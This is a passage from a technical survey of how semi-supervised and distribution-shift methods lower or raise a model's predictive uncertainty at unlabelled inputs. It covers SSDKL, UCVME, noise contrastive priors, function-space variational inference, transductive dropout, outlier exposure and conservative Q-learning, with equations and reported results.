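$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\log p(y_L\mid X_L,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{V}\big[f(\tilde{x}_j)\big]$$

Here X_L and y_L are the labelled inputs and their labels, and θ contains the network weights and the kernel parameters. With a fixed kernel, the penalty is constant and does not affect training. If training can adjust φ_f² and φ_l but not the features, it can lower the variances by reducing the function's amplitude or increasing the length scale, but it cannot bring one unlabelled input closer to the labelled data relative to another. SSDKL can do this because it learns the features.

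Jean and colleagues prove that minimising this loss is a form of posterior regularisation. The general problem is to find a distribution q over functions f and parameters θ that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f,\theta)\,\Vert\,p(f,\theta\mid D)\big)+\Omega(q)$$

where Ω is the added requirement. Without Ω, the solution is the ordinary posterior. The proof restricts q to distributions that put all their probability on a single parameter setting. For any such setting, the best distribution over functions is the usual Gaussian process posterior, so only the setting itself remains to be found. With a uniform prior on the parameters, the KL term reduces to the negative log marginal likelihood plus a constant. Setting Ω to λn/m times the sum of the variances then gives n times the SSDKL loss.

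The theorem shows that the penalty changes the features and kernel parameters but not the calculation that turns them into a prediction. The reported variance is conditional on a single set of features, so it excludes uncertainty about whether those features, which the penalty influences, are the right ones.

### How lowering the variance moves the prediction

A penalty on variance changes the prediction as well as the stated uncertainty. Suppose there is one labelled input with y = 1, both kernel parameters are again 1, and the noise variance is 0.01. An unlabelled input whose features lie at distance d from the labelled one then has predicted mean k/1.01 and variance 1 − k²/1.01, where k = exp(−d²/2).

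| Distance between features | Predicted mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Moving the features from distance 2 to distance 0.5 cuts the variance from 0.98 to 0.23 and raises the prediction from 0.13 to 0.87, without any new label. With one labelled example, the marginal likelihood does not depend on where the unlabelled input lies, so it does not penalise the move. If the network is flexible enough, training can reduce the distance to zero.

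The move reduces the error if the true value at the unlabelled input is above about 0.50, halfway between the old and new predictions. If the true value is 0.9, the error falls from 0.77 to 0.03. If it is −1, the model becomes less accurate but much more confident. The error grows from 1.13 to 1.87 while the standard deviation falls from 0.99 to 0.48, so the distance from the prediction to the true value grows from 1.1 to 3.9 standard deviations.

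The variance also doesn't indicate which labelled example an unlabelled input should approach. Suppose a second labelled input, far from the first, has y = −1. An unlabelled input at distance 0.5 from either one has a variance of 0.23, but its prediction is 0.87 near the first and −0.87 near the second. Which one it approaches depends mostly on where it starts, because the pull weakens quickly with distance. At distance 3 the variance changes about a hundred times more slowly than at distance 2.

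In a real network, the unlabelled inputs cannot move independently, because the network computes the same features for every input. Jean and colleagues argue that the penalty therefore discourages features that explain only quirks of the labelled sample. Suppose a model predicts village wealth from satellite images, and all the labelled villages have metal roofs while some of the unlabelled ones have thatch. Features that ignore the roofing fit the labels equally well and lower the variance at the thatched villages. This improves the predictions if roofing is unrelated to wealth, but if thatch is a sign of poverty, the model will confidently overestimate the wealth of the thatched villages.

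Even without the penalty, deep kernel learning may group inputs too readily. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argue that maximising the marginal likelihood tends to correlate all the data points, including those that should stay separate, and that the resulting overfitting can be worse than in an ordinary network. Wilson and colleagues, who developed deep kernel learning, reply that this analysis treats the best signal variance as fixed when it depends on the kernel and the labels, and that accounting for this leaves a data-fit term that limits excessive correlation. They accept that the marginal likelihood can still be a poor guide to performance on new data. Their reply does not fully address SSDKL, because the data-fit term uses only the labelled examples and does not show where an unlabelled one belongs.

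### Results on tabular data and satellite images

Jean and colleagues tested SSDKL on eight regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for machine learning research. They drew the labelled, unlabelled and test examples at random from the same dataset, and compared SSDKL with deep kernel learning trained on the labels alone. The table gives the reduction in root-mean-square error, averaged over ten random splits. Negative numbers mean the penalty increased the error.

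| Number of labels | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the eight datasets | 5.24% | 4.20% | 3.32% | 5.81% | −0.70% | 2.09% |
| Datasets with lower error | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| CTslice | −13.92% | −22.48% | −11.96% | 5.64% | 15.21% | 5.80% |
| Electric | 32.41% | 4.96% | −2.72% | −13.93% | −5.47% | −8.71% |

The penalty lowered the error in 31 of the 48 combinations of dataset and label count. The typical gain is modest, and the largest losses are several times its size. The two datasets with the largest losses show opposite trends as the number of labels grows. On CTslice, which has 384 input variables, the penalty raised the error with few labels and lowered it with more. On Electric, which has six, it lowered the error most with 50 labels and raised it from 200 onwards. The number of labels alone therefore does not predict whether the penalty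 will help.

The choice of λ is one likely source of the variation. Jean and colleagues chose λ from 0.1, 1 and 10 by validating on a tenth of the labelled examples, which is only ten examples when there are 100 labels. They deliberately kept the validation set this small to match the position of a real user with few labels. They also report a statistically significant difference from deep kernel learning for every dataset at one or more label counts, which is a lenient standard because each dataset has six chances to meet it.

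SSDKL did much better than some methods borrowed from classification. One of these, mean teacher, trains a network to match a running average of its own earlier versions. With 100 labels, its median error was 44% higher than that of plain deep kernel learning. But mean teacher did not use a Gaussian process, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the variance penalty. On three of the datasets, including CTslice, a simple nearest-neighbour method that used only the labelled examples beat SSDKL with 100 labels.

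The second test was to predict a wealth index for villages in five African countries from satellite images, using 300 labelled villages. The inputs were 4,096 visual features from an existing image network, and the baseline was ridge regression.

| Reduction in error compared with ridge regression | Deep kernel learning | SSDKL |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 15.7% | 16.4% |
| Nigeria | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Tanzania | 9.2% | 15.5% |
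| Uganda | 13.8% | 12.1% |
| Rwanda | 21.3% | 25.4% |
| Median | 13.8% | 15.5% |

Most of the improvement over ridge regression came from deep kernel learning itself. The penalty raised the median reduction from 13.8% to 15.5%, helping in four countries and hurting in Uganda. A version of SSDKL with a second kernel for geographical location reached 17.9%, but Jean and colleagues do not report results for that version without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution to the 17.9% is unknown.

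Both sets of experiments measured only prediction error. A lower error is evidence that the learned features were better, but it does not show that the reduced variances matched the actual errors.

### Training uncertainty estimates to agree

Some later methods for semi-supervised regression train the model on pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions at unlabelled inputs. Classifiers can discard pseudo-labels with low confidence, but a numerical prediction has no confidence score. In *Semi-Supervised Deep Regression with Uncertainty Consistency and Variational Model Ensembling*, Dai, Li and Cheng (2023) therefore have the network estimate a variance for each input and give less weight to pseudo-labels with a high variance.

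Their method, UCVME, trains two networks side by side, each with dropout and with outputs for a mean ŷ and a log variance ẑ. For each unlabelled input, it runs both networks five times and averages the results, giving a pseudo-label ỹ and an average log variance z̃. Each network then minimises

$$(\hat{z}-\tilde{z})^2+\frac{(\hat{y}-\tilde{y})^2}{2e^{\tilde{z}}}+\frac{\tilde{z}}{2}$$

The first term, the consistency loss, pulls the two networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty together without favouring low values. Dai and colleagues reason that aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the input, so both networks should estimate the same amount for the same input. The second term pulls both networks' predictions towards their average, which reduces the spread between networks and between dropout samples. UCVME therefore lowers the part of the predictive variance at unlabelled inputs that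 usually represents epistemic uncertainty.

Two networks can agree on an estimate that is wrong, so Dai and colleagues sorted the unlabelled examples into ten groups by estimated variance and compared each group's pseudo-labels with the true labels. With the consistency loss, higher estimated variance corresponded much more clearly to larger error than without it. This supports using the estimates as weights, at least for unlabelled data from the same population as the labelled data.

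Accuracy also improved. When two networks estimated people's ages from photographs, with labels for 10% of the images, their mean absolute error was 5.40 years without the new components, 5.30 with the consistency loss, 5.31 with the averaged pseudo-labels, and 5.26 with both. UCVME was also trained on heart ultrasound videos, with a quarter of the labels, to estimate the share of blood pumped out with each beat. Its mean absolute error was 4.37 percentage points, compared with 4.58 for the two networks without the new components and 4.13 for a supervised model trained with all the labels.

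UCVME constrains only the outputs, whereas SSDKL's penalty shapes the features. *Contrastive Learning for Semi-Supervised Deep Regression with Generalized Ordinal Rankings* (2025) says UCVME improves accuracy and stability, but argues that such methods make training unstable because they don't constrain the features of unlabelled examples.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semi-Supervised Regression with Heteroscedastic Pseudo-Labels* that a large gap between a prediction and its pseudo-label can mean either that the pseudo-label is wrong or that it is right and the example is hard. A variance output trained together with the predictions rises in both cases, so the model also stops learning from hard examples with correct pseudo-labels.

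Their solution uses labelled data to judge the variances. At each step, the main network trains on labelled and pseudo-labelled examples, weighted by variances from a small second network. The second network is then adjusted so that the updated main network does better on a separate batch of labelled examples. This is called bi-level optimisation, because one training problem is nested inside another. On IMDB-WIKI, a collection of face photographs, with age labels used for 5% of them, the error was 9.51 years when every pseudo-label had the same variance, 9.91 when the variances were trained jointly with the predictions, and 9.18 with the bi-level method.

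Sun and colleagues also reran SSDKL and UCVME in a single codebase and averaged the results over six runs. UTKFace is the photo dataset that Dai and colleagues used, and STS-B contains pairs of sentences rated for similarity in meaning. Error is measured as mean absolute error in years for the two face datasets and as mean squared error for STS-B.

| Dataset and share of labels | Labels only | SSDKL | UCVME | Bi-level method |
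|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, 5% | 6.14 | 5.86 | 5.86 | 5.64 |
| UTKFace, 10% | 5.62 | 5.39 | 5.23 | 5.14 |
| UTKFace, 20% | 5.28 | 5.17 | 4.87 | 4.93 |
| IMDB-WIKI, 5% | 10.17 | 10.12 | 9.73 | 9.18 |
| IMDB-WIKI, 10% | 9.25 | 9.49 | 8.92 | 8.54 |
| IMDB-WIKI, 20% | 8.65 | 9.06 | 8.31 | 8.17 |
| STS-B, 5% | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.54 |
| STS-B, 10% | 1.52 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| STS-B, 20% | 1.33 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 1.25 |

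SSDKL and UCVME each beat training on the labels alone in seven of the nine settings. SSDKL had a higher error than the labels-only model on IMDB-WIKI with 10% and 20% of the labels, and UCVME had a higher error on STS-B with the same shares. On STS-B with 20% of the labels, SSDKL, by then seven years old, had the lowest error of all the semi-supervised methods compared. The bi-level method beat the labels-only model in all nine settings, and it is the only one of the three that uses labelled examples to check whether its uncertainty estimates help.

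## The case for raising uncertainty on unseen inputs

Lowering uncertainty makes sense if unseen inputs resemble the labelled ones. If they do not, the labelled data contain little information about them, and a good model should be less certain there than on familiar inputs. A Gaussian process with a commonly used kernel does this automatically, because its variance returns to the prior level as the distance from the labelled examples grows. A neural network may not, because its loss depends only on its predictions at labelled inputs, and its predictions elsewhere depend on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate.

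A network that outputs a variance can extend the noise trend in its labelled data to distant inputs without accounting for the lack of data there. Suppose the labelled inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.5 over that range. If the network continues the logarithm of the variance as a straight line, it will predict a variance of about 0.001 at an input of 10, far from any data. If the noise variance had doubled over the labelled range instead, it would predict about 1,000.

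Averaging over plausible parameters helps only if those parameters give different predictions away from the data. In a one-dimensional example from Chan and colleagues, the labelled inputs centre on 7 and the unlabelled ones on 11. Ordinary dropout gave suitable intervals near the labelled inputs but was overconfident at the unlabelled ones. Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights, can fail in the same way. Their usual prior treats each weight as an independent Gaussian variable, and it is hard to tell what that implies about the function the network computes.

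Several methods therefore add a penalty that trains the model's uncertainty directly at unlabelled inputs. Each requires a choice of where to apply the penalty and how uncertain the model should be there.

### Noisy copies of the training inputs

It is impossible to sample every input that differs from the training data. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, propose that it is enough to raise the uncertainty just outside the training data, because the effect will spread outwards. They create the penalised inputs by adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs, x̃ = x + ε, and pull the predictions there towards a wide Gaussian distribution. The loss is

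$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_y,\sigma_y^2)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

The variance σ_y² sets the desired uncertainty, and the mean μ_y sets the default prediction. Hafner and colleagues set μ_y to the label of the original training input, so the target for the noisy copy is a much wider distribution centred on that label. The penalty therefore depends on the labels more than most penalties on unseen inputs do. Setting μ_y to a fixed value such as zero would remove this dependence, but would also pull the predictions towards that value.

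The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence determines which mistakes are penalised most. Suppose the wide distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and the model predicts the same mean. In the loss above, the penalty is then 47.2 if the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.1, and only 1.8 if it predicts 10. Reversing the order swaps the two penalties. The loss above therefore penalises overconfidence much more than excessive caution, although Hafner and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two orders in preliminary experiments.

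For Bayesian networks, the penalty applies to the distribution of the predicted mean and not to the separate noise output, so it raises only the epistemic part of the predictive variance. This matters for active learning, in which the model selects which inputs to label next. A new label is most useful where epistemic uncertainty is high and noise is low, and a model that does not separate the two will waste labels on noisy inputs.

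Hafner and colleagues ran a one-dimensional test in which models could obtain labels only within two bands of inputs and were evaluated everywhere else. The researchers measured the negative log predictive density, which is high when a model gives little probability to the true value. It averaged 10.3 for an ordinary Bayesian network and 130 million for a network with a variance output but no distribution over its weights, which shows how heavily this measure can penalise confident mistakes. Models with noise contrastive priors did better than both.

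The second test used records of 700,000 flights to predict delays, with 100,000 later flights as test data. The models started with 10 labels and acquired 10 more every 50 passes through the data. The Bayesian network fitted its labelled flights about equally well with and without the noise contrastive prior. On the later flights, its predictive density got steadily worse without the prior. With the prior, the density was much better, and the prediction error was lower at every noise level tried.

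These results combine two effects, since a model with better uncertainty estimates also chooses better training data. When all 700,000 flights had labels, the prior no longer helped. It left the negative log predictive density at 4.38 and raised the root-mean-square error from 24.59 to 24.71 minutes. This fits the argument for raising uncertainty, because a large labelled sample of similar flights leaves little epistemic uncertainty to represent.

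### Points where the data are sparse

Widening the distribution of the predicted mean can also make the mean less accurate, because the same weights determine both. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) criticise noise contrastive priors for this in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*. They use separate networks for the mean and the variance, train the mean first, and apply the penalty only when they train the variance, so the penalty cannot affect the mean.

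Their variance networks describe a distribution over the precision τ, the inverse of the noise variance. For each input they return the two parameters of a gamma distribution q(τ | x), which covers positive numbers. A fixed gamma prior p(τ) represents the level of uncertainty that the model should fall back on. Training minimises

$$\sum_i\Big\{-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\tau)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\tau\mid x_i)\Vert p(\tau)\big)\Big\}+\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\tau\mid\tilde{x}_j)\Vert p(\tau)\big)$$

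At a penalised input only the KL term applies, so the variance there moves towards the level set by the prior.

Segonne and colleagues find the inputs to penalise by first estimating the density of the training inputs with a mixture of Gaussians. They then start from training inputs and move step by step towards regions of lower density. In a simple example, penalising points just outside the data was enough to give the desired uncertainty much further away, which supports Hafner and colleagues' assumption that the effect spreads. However, a poor density estimate can put the points in irrelevant places.

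The comparison covered nine methods on 24 regression datasets. Half of the datasets were copies with an artificial shift, in which the middle third of an input variable's values appeared only in the test data. The table shows the number of datasets on which each method had the best average score.

| Measure | With penalised inputs | Same model without them | Noise contrastive prior | Ordinary Bayesian network |
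|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the true values | 2 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Error of the predicted mean | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Match between variance and squared error | 2 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

Noise contrastive priors never had the lowest error, as the criticism predicts. But the penalised inputs did not improve the uncertainty estimates on the measures that compare them with the test labels. The method came closest to the prior on 23 of the 24 datasets, but this only confirms that the penalty has its intended effect in training. Segonne and colleagues acknowledge that the extra uncertainty worsened the fit to the test labels, but consider this acceptable if the estimates are safer.

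### A prior over functions

A more general approach is to specify how plausible functions behave everywhere, and to penalise a network for departing from that description. Bayesian networks usually approximate the posterior by variational inference, which looks for the best distribution q within a tractable family. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, apply this to distributions over functions f instead of weights, and maximise

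$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D\mid f)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$$

Here p is a prior over functions, such as a Gaussian process. Sun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two distributions over functions equals the largest divergence found by comparing them at any finite set of inputs X:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)=\sup_X\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f_X)\Vert p(f_X)\big)$$

where f_X lists the function's values at those inputs. No one can check every set, so they sample some training inputs and some random points from the region where the model will make predictions. In most experiments this region extended beyond the training data by half their range on each side. They also tried searching for the set with the largest divergence, but the model generalised poorly. They suggest that such a search favours points close to the training data, leaving nothing to make the network follow the prior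 elsewhere.

This penalty does not always raise uncertainty. In one experiment, the labels followed a sine wave with a gap in the middle of the data. A prior for periodic functions led the network to continue the wave beyond the data, whereas a prior for smooth functions does not favour this continuation. In both cases, the network's predictions were close to those of a Gaussian process with the same prior, but slightly less uncertain. The model's confidence at unseen inputs therefore has to be justified by the prior.

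The method had a lower error than an ordinary Bayesian network on four of five small regression datasets with random test splits. Sun and colleagues also used it to choose actions under uncertainty in six decision problems. The best version had an average regret of 40.9, where 100 corresponds to random choices. An ordinary Bayesian network with 500 hidden units had an average regret of 66.2, but dropout, which doesn't use a prior over functions, had 41.7.

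### When the divergence is infinite

The function-space objective has a mathematical flaw that Sun and colleagues noted was possible. In *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) prove that the KL divergence is infinite for nearly all common Bayesian neural networks if the prior is a Gaussian process that a finite number of parameters cannot describe. The objective is then minus infinity for every candidate q, so it cannot be used to choose the best one.

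A model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, shows why. Its value at x = 2 is always twice its value at x = 1, so the possible pairs of values all lie on one line. A typical Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole plane and gives that line zero probability. The KL divergence is infinite whenever q puts probability where p has none, so here it is already infinite with two points. A network with many weights can fit more points before the divergence becomes infinite, but the number of points is still limited because the network has finitely many weights.

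In practice, Sun and colleagues compare the distributions at a limited number of points, where the divergence is usually finite. Burt and colleagues tested this approximation on Bayesian linear regression, for which they could calculate the exact posterior. The approximate methods all overfitted to some extent, as expected when comparing distributions at a limited set of points underestimates the penalty. Good test scores can hide this, because a poor approximation to a poorly specified model may still predict well.

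In *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) restrict the prior over functions to one produced by a prior on the same network's weights. The divergence between the approximate posterior and the prior over functions is then finite, because it cannot exceed the finite divergence between the corresponding distributions over weights. At each training step, they approximate the network by a linear function of its weights and compute the divergence at sampled "context points". They choose a prior with high variance at these points, so penalising the divergence raises uncertainty there.

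This solution leaves much less freedom to choose a prior. Cinquin and Bamler (2024) object in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* that it brings back the difficulty of choosing priors on weights, and that rounding errors can still make training unstable. They keep the Gaussian process prior and change the divergence. For M sampled points, their estimate adds γM to the diagonal of both covariance matrices before comparing them, so that both distributions have nonzero variance in every direction.

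In the one-weight example, suppose the prior makes the two function values independent with variance 1, and w has mean zero and variance 0.2. The ordinary divergence is infinite. Adding γ = 0.1 to the diagonals of both covariance matrices gives a divergence of 0.74, adding 0.01 gives 1.81, and adding 0.0001 gives 4.11. The regularised divergence is finite for any positive γ, but it grows as γ shrinks. Choosing γ therefore also means choosing how strongly to penalise a network for the functions it cannot represent.

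Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, use context points with an ordinary network that has one set of weights. For each output they add the penalty

$$\frac{\tau_f}{2}\,f(\tilde{X})^{\top}K^{-1}f(\tilde{X})$$

where f(X̃) lists the output's values at the context points, τ_f sets the strength, and K is a covariance matrix computed from the network's features at fixed parameters. This pulls the outputs towards zero, much like the output penalty for linear regression, but allows larger values where K gives them a larger variance. In a classifier, smaller scores mean less confident predictions.

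### Transductive dropout

Chan and colleagues already have the unlabelled inputs on which the model will make predictions, so they do not need to invent inputs or specify a prior over functions. They treat membership of this target set as a sign that the model should be less certain, because the labelled data represent the target population poorly. They give each labelled input the auxiliary label z = 0 and each target input z = 1, and train the model's predictive variance to distinguish the two groups.

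Let v(x) be the variance of the predictions at x over repeated dropout samples. The method converts it into a number between 0 and 1,

$$\hat{z}(x)=1-\frac{1}{1+v(x)}=\frac{v(x)}{1+v(x)}$$

and treats the result as the probability that x is a target input. The penalty should be the cross-entropy of these probabilities, which for n labelled and m target inputs is

$$\Omega=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1-\hat{z}(x_i)\big)-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\hat{z}(\tilde{x}_j)$$

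Equation 7 of the paper omits both minus signs. Because the method minimises this penalty, the printed version would raise the variance at labelled inputs and lower it at target inputs, the opposite of the stated aim. With the correct signs, a labelled input contributes log(1 + v), which is smallest when the variance v is zero. A target input contributes log(1 + 1/v), which is 2.40 for a variance of 0.1, 0.69 for 1 and 0.10 for 10. This contribution keeps falling as the variance grows, so only the labelled inputs and the other parts of the loss limit the variance at target inputs.

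Ordinary dropout uses the same rate for every input, which gives the model little control over where its variance is high. Chan and colleagues add a second network that takes the input and returns a dropout rate for it. In their one-dimensional example, the learned rates stayed close to 0.18 for labelled inputs and varied much more for target inputs. For one layer with fixed weights, the variance is proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the rate. Raising r from 0.18 can therefore increase the variance by at most about 70%, reached at r = 0.5, and larger increases require larger weights.

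### Prostate cancer patients in two countries

In the main experiment, Chan and colleagues trained a model to predict prostate cancer mortality, using labelled records of 240,486 American patients and unlabelled records of 10,086 British patients. They used the British patients' outcomes only for evaluation. The British patients were older on average and had higher Gleason scores, which grade how abnormal the tumour cells look, but their cancers were at earlier clinical stages. Chan and colleagues chose each method's settings using a held-out tenth of the American records, selected to resemble the British patients.

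They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to test whether the standard deviation of each prediction could identify the model's mistakes. Here the AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher standard deviation than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table also gives the AUROC for predicting mortality itself.

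| Method | Predicting mortality | Predicting errors | Average width of 95% interval | Average standard deviation when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 0.729 | 0.730 | 0.093 | 0.025 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.761 | 0.782 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Dropout with one learned rate | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.151 | 0.066 |
| Input-dependent rates, no penalty | 0.836 | 0.808 | 0.197 | 0.068 |
| Transductive dropout | 0.861 | 0.857 | 0.130 | 0.110 |

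The most informative comparison is with the version that lacks the penalty, because both have input-dependent dropout rates. The penalty raised the error-prediction AUROC from 0.808 to 0.857. It also narrowed the average interval while increasing the standard deviation on wrong predictions, so the gain came from moving uncertainty towards the cases the model got wrong, not from raising it everywhere.

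The AUROC depends only on the order of the standard deviations. Multiplying them all by ten would leave it unchanged, so a value of 0.857 does not show that the model is calibrated.

Chan and colleagues also estimated the effect on treatment, assuming that doctors treat patients whose risk exceeds 15% and that an expert correctly reassesses anyone whose interval reaches that level. With transductive dropout, 189 more patients would receive treatment, compared with 18 more without the penalty and 8 more with ordinary dropout. These figures don't account for the work of reassessing patients, which a model could increase by widening its intervals.

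They repeated the test on three small public datasets, selecting test cases from one end of the data to create a shift. Transductive dropout had the highest error-prediction AUROC on all three: 0.975 for breast cancer, 0.877 for iris flowers and 0.951 for wines. Without the penalty, the values were 0.945, 0.657 and 0.890. On the iris and wine data, its margins of error overlapped with those of the best competing method.

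### Is being a target input a sign of ignorance?

The penalty's formula shows what the premise implies. Let p(x) be the density of the labelled inputs and p′(x) that of the target inputs. If nothing else restricted the variance, the cross-entropy would be smallest when ẑ(x) equals the share of all inputs near x that are target inputs. The variance would then be

$$v(x)=\frac{m\,p'(x)}{n\,p(x)}$$

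This is partly reasonable, since more labelled data near x lower the variance. It also means that a British patient who resembles many Americans need not get a high variance just for being British. But the formula also depends on the target data, which don't affect how much the model has learned.

With no shift, p′ equals p and the variance is m/n everywhere. For the prostate data this is 0.042, a standard deviation of about 0.2 in the predicted risk. Collecting twice as many unlabelled British records would double the variance without changing what is known about mortality. The trained model's intervals had an average width of 0.13, so the rest of the training evidently kept the variance well below 0.042.

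The one-dimensional example has 50 inputs of each kind, and both distributions have a variance of 4. The formula then simplifies to exp(x − 9). The points x = 3 and x = 11 are equally far from the centre of the labelled inputs, so labelled data are equally sparse at both. Yet the variance is 0.002 at x = 3 and 7.4 at x = 11, because the target inputs lie on one side. This does little harm if the model only makes predictions for the target set, but it would mislead anyone who used the model on a new input near 3.

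The penalty can also conflict with the aim Chan and colleagues state for it, that the variance at target inputs should be higher where labelled inputs are rarer. Suppose there are as many target inputs as labelled ones. At one input, both densities are 0.01. At another, the labelled density is 0.1 and the target density is 0.5. Labelled data are ten times rarer at the first input, so the variance should be higher there, but the formula gives a variance of 1 at the first input and 5 at the second.

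Whether a difference between the populations matters also depends on what the model predicts. If British hospitals recorded test results to more decimal places, a flexible network could easily recognise British patients, and the penalty would raise its uncertainty about them without any medical reason. Conversely, if a new treatment changed survival in Britain but not the patients' recorded characteristics, the penalty would not raise the network's uncertainty. Chan and colleagues assume covariate shift, which rules out only the second case.

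Their own data offer some support for the premise. The average age at diagnosis was 66 in the American data, 70 in the British data and 74 among the patients whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. The average level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker for the disease, rose in the same order, from 14.8 to 18.4 to 28.6. Errors were therefore most common among patients who, like the British population, were older and had higher antigen levels than the American average. This may partly reflect aleatoric uncertainty, since outcomes could be harder to predict for older and sicker patients, however many similar records the model was trained on.

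### Auxiliary sets of outliers

For semantic shift, the premise is easier to defend. If an image shows none of the known classes, high uncertainty is appropriate however many such images are available. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich based outlier exposure on this idea in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). For a classifier with K classes, the method adds a cross-entropy with equal class probabilities as the target, computed on an auxiliary set of m outliers:

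$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)-\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(c\mid\tilde{x}_j)$$

The average over classes in the second term has its minimum, log K, when every class has probability 1/K. It exceeds this minimum by KL(u‖p), the same divergence as in label smoothing.

This target corrects confident predictions more strongly than rewarding entropy would. For two classes, the derivative of the outlier term with respect to the classifier's score is p − 0.5, where p is the probability of the first class. At a 99–1 prediction, this is 0.49, compared with 0.05 for the entropy. Rewarding entropy would therefore have little effect on the outliers where the network is most confident.

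Outlier exposure assumes that training on one set of outliers will help the network recognise others. Rudner and colleagues tested a similar assumption with their variational method, using either random single-colour images or a related dataset as context points. The related dataset was handwritten Japanese characters for a clothing classifier, and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The test outliers came from other datasets. The AUROC here measures how well a model's uncertainty separates these outliers from ordinary test images.

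| Method | Clothing against handwritten digits | Clothing against letters | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.8700 | 0.7485 | 0.9465 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.8922 | 0.8317 | 0.9804 |
| Single-colour context images | 0.9623 | 0.9502 | 0.9476 |
| Related context images | 0.9980 | 0.9726 | 0.9807 |

Even single-colour images improved detection considerably on the clothing data, but they made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the related images only matched an ensemble that used no outliers. Training for high uncertainty on unfamiliar images can therefore generalise to other kinds of outlier, but how well depends on the images chosen.

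None of these outliers belonged to a known class, so the test does not cover covariate shift, where a high-uncertainty target could also reduce accuracy. Rudner and colleagues studied such a shift by training models to detect diabetic eye disease in American patients and testing them on Indian patients photographed with different equipment. Their method performed well, but ordinary dropout, which uses no context points, did better.

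## The case for holding outputs near a cautious value

Higher uncertainty at unfamiliar inputs only helps if it affects decisions. Many systems score a set of options and choose the one with the highest score, whatever the uncertainty. For these systems, some methods penalise the predicted value itself instead of its spread.

Holding outputs on unseen inputs near a cautious value can help because choosing the highest prediction favours overestimates. Suppose an engineer uses a model to score designs. Ten familiar designs have a true value of 1, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. A hundred unfamiliar designs have a true value of 0, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the highest unfamiliar score will be about 2.5 on average, so the engineer will almost always pick a worthless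 design. Lowering every unfamiliar score by 2 reduces the chance of this to about 8%. But an unfamiliar design with a true value of 2 would then score about 0, and the engineer would usually overlook it.

### Conservative Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Training moves the network's estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target

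$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where r is the observed reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of another policy's behaviour. The next state s′ is in the record, but the action a′ that the learned policy chooses there may not be. Since this policy favours actions with high Q-values, it tends to choose overestimated ones, and the target passes the overestimate back to earlier states. The offline agent cannot try the action and discover the mistake.

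Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a penalty on the Q-values to the usual squared error:

$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

At each step, the method takes states from the record, pushes down the Q-values of the actions the current policy π would choose there, and pushes up the Q-values of the recorded actions. If the policy's actions have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones, the two effects cancel.

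The result is easiest to see when a table stores a separate Q-value for each state and action. Let π_β(a | s) be the share of visits to state s in which the record contains action a. For fixed targets, the loss is smallest when each Q-value differs from its target by

$$-\lambda\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

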